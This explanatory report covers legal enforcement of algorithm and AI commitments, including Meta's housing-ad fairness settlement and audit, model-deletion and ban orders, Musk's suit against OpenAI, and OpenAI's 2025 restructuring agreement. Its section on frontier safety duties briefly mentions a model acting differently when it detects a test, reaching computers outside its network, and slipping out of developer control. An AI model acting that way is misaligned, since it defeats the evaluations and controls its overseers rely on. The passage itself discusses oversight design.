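| Measure and limit | Target by April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
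|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, within 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, within 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Slightly lower targets covered all housing advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

Meta and the Justice Department had signed the settlement in June 2022 without knowing any of these numbers, because the system did not exist yet. They gave themselves until December to agree on them, with monthly meetings about the system's progress, and the court later allowed a few extra days. If they failed to agree, the settlement would become void and the department would take Meta to court. Meta's release from the government's claims took effect only when the system went live. These terms gave Meta a strong reason to offer targets that the department could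 accept.

### Who checked the results

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as outside reviewer, the department consented, and Meta paid. Meta had to report every four months and give Guidehouse whatever information it needed to verify each report. The court would settle any dispute over access. If Meta missed its targets, it had to explain why and say how it would fix the problem. After two missed periods in a row, either side could start the settlement's dispute procedure, which returned the matter to the judge.

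The reviewer confirmed in mid-2023 that Meta had met its first targets, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers the May–August 2024 results in the table. Guidehouse recalculated all of Meta's coverage figures, got the same numbers, and found that each one exceeded its target.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both calculations started from totals that Meta had compiled for each advertisement. Guidehouse could not see data on individual users, so it tried to compensate by inventing 10 million combinations of surname and postal area, assigning these imaginary people to 10,000 imaginary advertisements, and checking how Meta's process handled them.

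The surnames were necessary because Meta does not store its users' race. It estimates race from surname and location, using census-based probabilities, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. Guidehouse found that the results depended on the probability threshold Meta used to assign someone a race, and it accepted Meta's 50% threshold as standard practice. Guidehouse counted advertisements with serious sampling or data problems as failures, and Meta still met every target by at least 2.9 percentage points.

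Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They bought pairs of identical advertisements for products such as hair care, golf and university courses, and labelled one in each pair as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. They aimed the advertisements at lists of North Carolina voters, whose public records include race and sex. Each advertisement ran for a day with a $20 budget, so the 36 pairs cost about $1,400.

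The system worked. The racial gap was over 10% in all 18 pairs that measured race when the system was off, and under 10% in all 18 when it was on. Gender gaps were mostly small even with the system off. These figures are less exact than the official ones because the researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline and because the two halves of each pair went to different, though similar, audiences.

The researchers also tested Meta's promise, which no court could enforce, to extend the system to employment and credit advertisements. Meta had not agreed to any public targets for these. The researchers ran the hair-care advertisement, which tended to reach Black women, under each label and with no label. Black users made up 43–44% of the audience with the housing label, 55–60% with the employment or credit label, and 60–65% with no label. One advertisement tested on three audiences is a small sample,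 but the results suggest that the binding targets made Meta do more than it did voluntarily with the same system.

### How a company could meet the target and miss the point

The usual objection to fixed metrics is that companies will optimise the number and neglect its purpose. Imana and colleagues found several ways the settlement's text allowed this. They did not show that Meta had used the first two, but their experiments suggest the third was a real problem.

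The targets count impressions, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal delivery if the baseline were 50:50. The researchers' solution is to count the people reached.

The targets also count an advertisement with 1,000 impressions the same as one with a million. Meta could, in theory, correct the small ones and use its permitted failures on the largest. The researchers examined nearly 33,000 political advertisements that Meta had run in 2024 and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. A drafter could close this gap by setting separate targets for small and large advertisers and having the reviewer check which advertisements fail.

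The settlement did not stop Meta from narrowing a gap by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more in the other. In the researchers' tests, switching on Meta's system reduced the number of people reached by about 10% on average and raised the advertiser's cost per person by 12%. In four of six tests of the hair-care advertisement, both groups saw less of it. A minimum for total reach would prevent this and seems achievable, because when the researchers divided an advertiser's budget between groups instead, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at lower cost.

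These are mostly drafting failures, and the department could have fixed them in 2022 if it had noticed them. This was its first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, so it had no earlier settlement to learn from. Once the judgment was in force, the department could not rewrite the targets alone. The settlement allowed amendments that both sides agreed to, but if Meta had refused, it could have made the government satisfy the *Rufo* test.

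### After 27 June 2026

The court's supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after it began. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to stop prioritising claims based on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects. He also told them to review existing consent judgments based on that theory, on which the complaint against Meta partly relied.

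Neither side appears to have announced an extension or said whether Meta still runs the system. The department would have had weak grounds for asking for more time because, unlike Microsoft with its protocol manuals, Meta had met its targets in the published reports. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded that Meta's help page on special advertising categories still mentioned housing in August 2026. This shows only that the category still existed, since Meta could have kept the label after relaxing or removing the correction behind it.

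Anyone with a modest advertising budget could repeat the paired test to see whether the old gaps have returned. If they have, the government is free to sue, because its promise not to bring another case over the same allegations lasted only as long as the settlement. The Fair Housing Act is still in force, but it sets no coverage targets and does not require Meta to report to a reviewer. The settlement does well on durability up to its stated end and poorly after it, since no equal or stronger rule has clearly replaced it.

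### Deletion, bans and disclosure

Most settlements over algorithms set no numerical targets. Some require a company to destroy a model, limit who may use it, or explain its claims about accuracy. Such terms are simpler to write than Meta's targets, but they specify much less about how an algorithm must behave.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition software. The FTC alleged that it had misled many of them about whether face recognition was switched on, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. A 2021 consent order required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with any models and algorithms it had built from users' pictures. In 2022 the diet company WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo accepted a similar term in a federal court order and paid $1.5 million, because Kurbo's app had collected data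 from children under 13 without proper parental consent.

Model deletion takes away the benefit of breaking the law, which a small fine may not. It is also easy to state in an order, since a model either exists or it doesn't, but compliance is harder to check. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, but an outsider would struggle to find a hidden copy, or a newer model trained on the old one's output. Large language models learn from a vast number of sources, so destroying a whole model over a small part of its training data would be a drastic penalty, and retraining it without that data could be very expensive.

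A ban is easier to police when the use is visible. The FTC's 2023 settlement with Rite Aid barred the pharmacy chain from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had used the technology to spot suspected shoplifters without testing its accuracy, and staff had followed, searched or accused innocent customers. False matches were more likely in areas with many Black or Asian residents. After the ban, Rite Aid would have to test any such system before deployment and every year afterwards, and stop using it if it could not control the risks. Those conditions will probably never apply, since Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025.

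The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several other groups obtained broader limits from Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from billions of photos it had copied from the internet. They sued under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting biometric data. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed never to offer the database to most private companies and individuals nationwide, and to keep it from Illinois state and local agencies, including police, for five years. It could still sell to federal agencies and to police in other states. The settlement thus used one state's privacy law to restrict private access across the country, but it did not require the software to identify people more accurately.

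Texas dealt with accuracy through disclosure. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In 2024 the state's attorney general alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied this and settled without paying a penalty. For five years, if Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor check the claim. Hospitals can then judge the figure for themselves. Pieces must also warn customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses. The settlement does not require the tool to reach any particular level of accuracy.

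Meta's later settlement with the states over teenagers uses a much cruder number than the housing targets, a limit of two hours a day. Rijo (2026), in *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, reports that Meta has six months to comply and that the terms become stricter if its competitors also sign. A parent can check the limit with a clock, provided Meta knows that the user is a teenager. The clause about competitors is another way to address the problem the tobacco negotiators faced with rivals that do not sign.

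### Which frontier safety duties could a court measure?

Compliance with the housing settlement could be checked because the department had narrowed its complaint about delivery to one kind of unequal treatment in one system, and both sides had accepted the same data and formula. Meta also ran so many housing advertisements, each a new test of the system, that a percentage was a meaningful measure of compliance and a single failure did limited harm. Some duties to prevent dangerous behaviour in frontier models, the most capable AI systems, share these features much more than others do.

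Incident reporting comes closest. A decree could define an incident, such as an unreleased model gaining access to a computer outside the company's network, and set a deadline for reporting it. Facebook's 2020 order did something similar for privacy. A reviewer could compare the reports with the company's logs. The number of incidents would be a poor target because a company can reduce it by looking less carefully, so the decree should also specify what the company must log and how long it must keep the records.

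Access for outside evaluators is also easy to verify, since the evaluators can say whether they got it. The housing settlement offers a usable procedure for resolving disputes. If Meta and the reviewer disagreed about data, they had ten business days to resolve the dispute, the parties had another twenty, and then the court would decide. Six weeks hardly mattered for advertisements that ran for years under the same system, but an AI company could release a new model in that time. An AI decree would therefore need a faster process or a rule barring the release until the court decides.

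A court can check whether a company ran the agreed pre-release tests, who ran them and whether the results arrived before the launch, but it is much harder to tell whether a model that passes them is safe. The result depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out a dangerous ability, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Fixed tests would also become less informative during a four-year decree, because they may be too easy for new models or the questions may have appeared in the training data.

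The housing settlement's best safeguard against becoming outdated is that it left its numbers to be set later. An AI decree could likewise require the parties to agree on new tests every year, let independent evaluators keep some questions secret, and revive the original lawsuit if the talks failed. This would keep the tests current, but every renewal would also give the company a chance to bargain for easier ones. The threat of reviving the lawsuit is weak if the plaintiff has lost interest, as the Justice Department seems to have done with disparate impact.

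The duty to prevent loss of control fits this model worst. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers can no longer correct or stop. There is no agreed measure of how close a system is to that point, and there are too few past cases to calculate a rate. A tolerance like Meta's would make no sense either, because an order that 91.7% of a company's models must remain under human control would permit loss of control over the rest.

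A decree could still require precautions that a court can verify, such as restricted internet access, regular shutdown drills and monitoring of what a model does during training. Complying with them would be evidence of care, but a lab could do so and still lose control of a model. The remaining option is to specify who decides whether a model is safe enough and what evidence they must see first, as OpenAI has done by giving a board committee the power to halt a release. A judge can check that such a committee met, received the test results and had the authority to stop the release, but has no formula for checking whether it decided correctly.

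## Can a founder or a rival hold an AI lab to its mission in court?

OpenAI's safety committee belongs to a nonprofit, so the committee can halt a release only while the nonprofit controls the business. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and now owns a competitor, spent more than two years asking courts to hold OpenAI to its nonprofit mission. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and no court decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

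### From a state complaint to a federal trial

Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman and others. According to its incorporation papers, it would develop AI for the public's benefit and not for anyone's private gain. Musk donated $38 million, according to the trial evidence described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). By 2017 the founders were arguing over how to raise the billions they needed and whether Musk would control any for-profit arm. He left the board in February 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary the next year, and Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion.

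In February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI in California state court, mainly for breach of contract. He said the founders had agreed to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and share its technology openly. He had no signed agreement, and OpenAI published old emails in which he had discussed for-profit plans himself. He withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. No judge had ruled on his claims, so he was free to sue again.

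Musk sued in federal court on 5 August 2024 and expanded the case in November to 26 claims. His AI company, xAI, and former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis joined as plaintiffs, and Microsoft became a defendant. Musk also named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant because Bonta had not responded to Musk's attempts to bring him in as a plaintiff.

Most of these claims never reached the jury. The judge dismissed some and postponed others, and Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman remained, and the main one was breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone hands over property that the recipient must use for a particular charitable purpose, and Musk said OpenAI had diverted his donations to a business. The other, unjust enrichment, was that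 the defendants had gained wealth they could not fairly keep. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, which turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter. He also sought about $134 billion. In April 2026, weeks before the trial, he asked that any money go to OpenAI's nonprofit and that the court remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. OpenAI called this a "legal ambush" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms*, 2026) and complained that the change raised a host of new issues just before trial (Perlman, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*, 2026).

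These orders would have changed who owned and ran OpenAI, but none would have required it to test a model or report an incident. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also kept AI safety out of the trial, saying that there might one day be a federal trial about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". She repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about safety and did not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it.

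### Why donors usually cannot sue

Donors no longer own the money they give to a charity, and they have often taken a tax deduction for it. The money is supposed to benefit the public, but an ordinary member of the public has too small a stake to sue over its use. American law therefore normally leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who acts for the public. This also spares charities from spending their funds to defend against lawsuits by disappointed donors.

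Attorneys general, however, have many charities to supervise and few staff to do it, and they may also hesitate to confront a large employer in their state. A donor may know more about what the charity promised and care more about making it keep those promises. Legal opinion has moved somewhat in donors' favour. The Restatements, summaries of American law that judges often follow, used to deny donors a general right to enforce a charitable trust, but the latest version on trusts gives one to the settlor, the person who created the trust.

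In March 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California followed the newer view in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She accepted, for the purposes of that motion, that Musk could sue as a settlor if his donations had created a trust. That will encourage other donors to sue, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

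Musk's case supports both sides of the argument over donors' rights. He had taken part in the founding discussions and could afford years of litigation. But he owned a company that would benefit if OpenAI were weakened, and in February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The judge wrote that the offer undermined his claim that a sale would cause irreparable harm. Bonta's office declined to join the suit that spring, telling Musk's lawyers that it did not see how the case served the public interest.

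California law lets the attorney general authorize a private person to sue as a "relator". Musk and Zilis asked for this status, but Attorney General Bonta had not replied by March 2025. The arrangement could work well against an AI lab that has drifted from its mission, because a well-informed insider would do the work of litigating while a public official decided whether the case deserved to go ahead. But it depends on the official wanting the case brought, and Bonta evidently did not want this one.

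### The refusal of a preliminary injunction

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain OpenAI while the case continued. To get one, a plaintiff must usually show that he is likely to win, that without the order he will suffer harm a court cannot repair later, and that the order would be fair and in the public interest. Gonzalez Rogers refused all four of Musk's requests on 4 March 2025.

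| What Musk and his fellow plaintiffs wanted to stop | Why the judge refused |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft discouraging investors from funding competitors | xAI relied mostly on news articles, had no statement from an investor confirming its theory, and had itself raised over $11 billion |
| OpenAI and Microsoft sharing board members | Both people concerned had left OpenAI's board before the plaintiffs made this claim |
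| OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit | It was a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust |
| OpenAI doing business with companies in which the defendants had a financial stake | Neither Musk nor Zilis was among the people whom California law allows to sue over self-dealing |

Musk had no gift agreement to support his third and most important request, so he relied on emails. In September 2017, for example, he told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The judge found such messages "highly suggestive" but not enough, partly because OpenAI had evidence that Musk had himself considered turning it into a for-profit.

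She was more sympathetic to the rest of his argument. If a trust existed, she wrote, fairness and the public interest would both favour stopping a breach, and using the public's money to fund a conversion would cause irreparable harm. She offered a trial on this claim as early as autumn 2025, but later set it for spring 2026. The ruling was a warning to OpenAI, and Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor quoted by Local News Matters, considered it a win for Musk despite the refusal.

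By the time of the trial, Musk's lawyers had found another legal basis for claiming a trust. Under California's law on charitable fundraising, a charity that solicits and accepts a donation for a declared purpose holds the donation in trust for that purpose. According to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026), the two sides disagreed over whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" Musk's money in the legal sense. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that no evidence showed any restriction on his gifts (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

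A future donor could avoid most of this argument by putting the conditions in writing. In 2005 a California appeals court allowed a donor to sue UCLA's foundation over its use of a $1 million gift for a medical professorship, because the gift came with explicit conditions. Someone who funds a new nonprofit lab could state what the money is for, which structural changes would breach the agreement, and who may enforce it.

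### The verdict and the appeal

The trial began on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The jury was advisory, meaning that it gave its view of the facts but the judge made the final decision. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had brought both of his claims too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding, saying that substantial evidence supported it, and dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft.

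Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, a period that normally starts when the plaintiff discovers the breach or should have discovered it. devtake reports a cut-off of 5 August 2021, exactly three years before the federal complaint. Musk said that he realised what was happening only in late 2022, because of Microsoft's $10 billion deal. But OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm in 2019, and in September 2020 Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

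The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him. His complaint that he lost on a "calendar technicality" is therefore accurate in that the court left these questions open. But the time limit has a purpose, because investors had put billions into OpenAI's new structure by 2024, and undoing it would have been much easier in 2019.

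This rule makes it hard to enforce a lab's mission, because a founder has to sue soon after the first change of structure, when the change may look harmless and the lab can say it is still serving its purpose. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case, which is another reason a public official is better placed to do it.

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported on 26 May that Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase in the trial court on his antitrust claims. Those unresolved claims could delay the appeal, because a party can normally appeal only after the trial court has resolved the whole case or entered a separate judgment on part of it.

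Musk's chances on appeal look poor. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers indicated that timeliness was a factual question, according to Fortune (2026). Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thinks successful appeals on this point are very rare. Even if Musk wins, the likely result is another trial, where he would still have to prove that a trust existed.

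### What the trial made public

The dismissal placed no obligation on OpenAI, so any effect on its governance has to be indirect, most obviously through disclosure. More than 20 witnesses testified, according to The Ringer (2026), and the exhibits included founding emails from 2015 and Brockman's personal journal.

Some of this evidence concerned executives' financial interests, including Brockman's stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm, which was worth about $30 billion. Altman held stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in other companies, including the energy company Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras, which have since made multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI. These stakes do not prove wrongdoing, since a charity's board may lawfully approve a deal in which a director has an interest if it follows the proper steps. But they involve the same kind of conflict as the self-dealing claim that Gonzalez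 Rogers dismissed in 2025 because Musk and Zilis had no right to bring it. The attorney general has the right to bring such a claim and can now read the evidence.

Other testimony described how the nonprofit's board had used its powers. The board removed Altman in November 2023 for a lack of candour, and he was back within days. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that he had sown distrust among senior executives, though she had still wanted him to stay as chief executive. Outsiders had known little about how the board's safety committee worked before its chair told the court about releases the committee had delayed.

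Under cross-examination at trial, Musk also conceded that his company xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice he described as standard in the industry.

Unlike the cigarette makers after 1998, OpenAI has no duty to publish its internal documents. Much of this evidence became public only because the case went to trial, and an early settlement would probably have kept the testimony private. The evidence is also skewed, because each side chose what would embarrass the other and the judge excluded most of what the two sides might have said about safety.

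### Did the suit keep the nonprofit in control?

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business. On 5 May 2025 it said that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The reversal came two months after Gonzalez Rogers's warning, but the timing alone does not show that Musk's lawsuit caused it.

The attorneys general of California and of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, are more likely to have been decisive. Both offices were involved before the March ruling. California's office asked OpenAI for details of its conversion plans in early December 2024, before the company formally announced them. Later that month Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, told the federal court that she was reviewing the conversion. Law360 lists her brief among the papers in the injunction dispute, along with a motion by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta,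 to dismiss Musk's claims against him.

They also had more power over the outcome. Neither had to prove that a donor's emails had created a trust, and either could have sued to block the conversion. A long fight could have cost OpenAI $10 billion, because the Japanese investor SoftBank had reserved the right to cut its planned investment by that amount if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025. When OpenAI changed course, it attributed the decision to discussions with the two offices and with civic leaders.

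OpenAI was unlikely to credit Musk, so its explanation is weak evidence that his suit had no effect. He sued before the first known inquiry by either attorney general. The suit publicised OpenAI's founding promises and led a federal judge to say that an unlawful conversion would harm the public. His $97.4 billion bid also made it harder for OpenAI to put a low price on the nonprofit's assets. All this may have strengthened the attorneys general in the negotiations that led to the agreements of October 2025. Most likely the suit helped, but they would have insisted on some form of nonprofit control without it. Musk did not regard the result as a victory and went on trying to undo it.

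### When competitors sue each other

Two other suits by Musk's companies did not involve a charitable mission. In the first, xAI accused OpenAI of a coordinated campaign to hire xAI's engineers and obtain its trade secrets through them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for the second time on 15 June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to take xAI's secrets. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI may not amend its complaint again.

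OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees (Stanciuc's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026)). xAI appealed the dismissal, arguing in August that Lin had set an "impossibly high bar" for trade secret claims (MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026)). A win for xAI would have protected its own secrets, and a settlement might have restricted whom OpenAI could hire. Neither outcome would have made any AI model safer, and a hiring restriction could have harmed the engineers.

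The second suit could have done more for the public. In 2025 xAI and X, Musk's social network, sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court over ChatGPT's integration into iPhones. They argued that the partnership strengthened OpenAI and shut out other chatbots. A judgment for them might have opened the iPhone to every competitor, much as the Google search judgment benefits everyone by limiting exclusive deals.

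X and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company is now called, settled their antitrust claims against Apple. Katz (2026), in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, reports that Judge Mark Pittman dismissed the claims on 14 September 2026 and that the companies cannot bring them again. They did not disclose the settlement terms. The claims against OpenAI continued.

OpenAI filed an emergency motion the next day to see the agreement, arguing that its terms might undermine the remaining case (Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). Pittman ordered the companies to give him a copy to read privately (Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*). The court then refused to let OpenAI see the agreement, finding it irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI (Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

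Outsiders cannot tell whether the public gained anything from this settlement. If Apple promised to treat all chatbots equally, iPhone users will have more choice. If it promised special treatment for Musk's chatbot, smaller competitors could be worse off, and if it only paid money, nothing will change for users. Because the settlement is private, the Tunney Act does not apply to it, and the companies can change or cancel it whenever they both agree.

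The settlement does worse on legitimacy than any of the older cases. Pittman read it only to decide whether OpenAI could see it, and did not have to consider whether it was good for competition. The Justice Department or a state could still investigate the deal under antitrust law, but would first need a reason to suspect terms it has not seen.

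## What did OpenAI promise two attorneys general, and has it complied?

Unlike the settlement between Apple and Musk's companies, the agreement that let OpenAI restructure in October 2025 is public. It determines who appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, what they may consider when they make safety decisions, and who can stop the release of a model. No other known legal agreement governs so much of how a frontier AI lab is run. Neither California nor Delaware had sued OpenAI. Their attorneys general obtained the agreement by reviewing a corporate transaction that either of them could have asked a court to block.

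### Why OpenAI needed their consent

OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation, is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California. California law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state charities that operate there. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits everyone. Delaware Attorney General Jennings therefore represented "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

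OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have removed most of this authority. A separate company would have run the AI business, while the nonprofit kept some shares and funded work in health care, education and science. Once the charity lost control of OpenAI's technology, the attorneys general would have lost their authority over it too. Former employees made this argument in a 2025 open letter, Fortune reported. The Markup (2025) described a broader concern that startups would copy OpenAI, using a nonprofit's tax advantages until they were ready to make money.

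Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis. Bonta investigated for about a year and a half (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions". The consumer group Public Citizen wanted both officials to reject a plan that would have given the nonprofit a $100 billion stake (Public Citizen, *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*).

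The attorneys general negotiated instead of suing. A lawsuit might have preserved the old structure, but losing could have left them with no conditions. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring.

The table draws on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the change.

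| | Before, 2019–2025 | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Result, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Choice of the business's directors, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The nonprofit has no special right |
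| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant for more shares |

The deal was thus a large improvement on OpenAI's proposal, but it left the nonprofit with less than it already had. The warrant pays out only if the value of the shares rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this incentive will lead the nonprofit to prefer speed when caution would serve the public better.

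### Who controls the business

The California Department of Justice (2025) published the signed MOU, which has 28 numbered paragraphs. Most concern the relationship between the nonprofit and its new public benefit corporation (PBC), the for-profit company that builds and sells OpenAI's models.

Under paragraph 2, the nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and can also remove them. Control therefore does not depend on the 26% stake, which shrinks as new investors buy in.

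Paragraph 7 stops the PBC from weakening those shares. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, sell the company or its material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some acquisitions. It cannot amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

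The nonprofit's control has two weaknesses. One is in the PBC's charter, which lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit cast 26% of the votes against a removal, it would take about nine-tenths of the remaining votes to pass. That would be hard to get, and the nonprofit would choose the replacement, but a director who put the mission ahead of returns would still have some reason to worry about being removed.

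The other weakness is that the two boards share most of their members. When the restructuring took effect, every nonprofit director except one also sat on the PBC's board, so a nonprofit board that disciplined the PBC's directors would mostly be disciplining itself. Paragraph 21 requires these directors to take annual training on their separate duties, but the trainers are outside lawyers and the PBC's compliance officer.

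### Who decides whether a model is safe

Directors of a Delaware PBC normally balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose. On safety and security issues, Paragraph 8 instead requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission. Not For Private Gain describes this requirement as the foundation of the deal.

Paragraphs 9 to 11 give the main safety powers to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit and the PBC had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand precautions, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve as a PBC director but can attend all the PBC's board meetings.

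Suppose OpenAI's tests rate a new model below the danger threshold in the company's safety rules, but the committee thinks the testers did not try hard enough to make it misbehave. The committee can hold the model back until the testers try again. If the delay would cost the company a billion dollars in sales, neither the committee nor the PBC's board may count that loss against the delay.

The limits of the committee's authority are less clear, because the MOU does not define "safety and security". It relies on the committee's practice before the restructuring and on a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI has not published. The contract with the PBC is also private. Releasing a model that could help hackers would surely count as a safety decision, but lobbying against a safety law might not.

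The committee also depends on what others tell it. Paragraph 10 entitles Kolter to any information the PBC's board receives, but he has no right under it to hear about a problem in testing that managers never tell the board about. Paragraph 13 partly fills this gap, provided someone at the nonprofit knows what to ask for. It lets the nonprofit request the PBC's staff, research and models, free of charge, when it reasonably needs them. If the nonprofit and the PBC disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

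Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's mission statement no longer contained the word "safely" after the restructuring. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim argued there that the boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety if neither mission mentioned it. Paragraph 8 partly addresses this concern by singling out safety decisions regardless of the mission's wording. But it requires directors to judge those decisions by the mission alone, and a director could sincerely believe that releasing a powerful model quickly would benefit humanity.

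Two further promises are weaker than they sound. Paragraph 12 commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures" against risks to teenagers and others. Almost any measure would satisfy this clause, which is as vague as the order that LabMD persuaded a court to throw out. The attorneys general had written to OpenAI's board about child safety during their review, after a young Californian's suicide following long conversations with a chatbot (Briefly's *OpenAI reorg at risk as Attorneys General push AI safety*).

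Paragraph 4 requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, as its guide to carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. Yet the PBC's certificate of incorporation does not contain the promise, and Not For Private Gain doubts that the promise legally binds the company unless the certificate includes it.

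### What the attorneys general get to see

Paragraph 17 requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Delaware law does not require an ordinary PBC to report publicly. Under paragraph 18, Bonta's office can meet members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year and senior PBC staff every quarter. OpenAI must supply timely information before these meetings.

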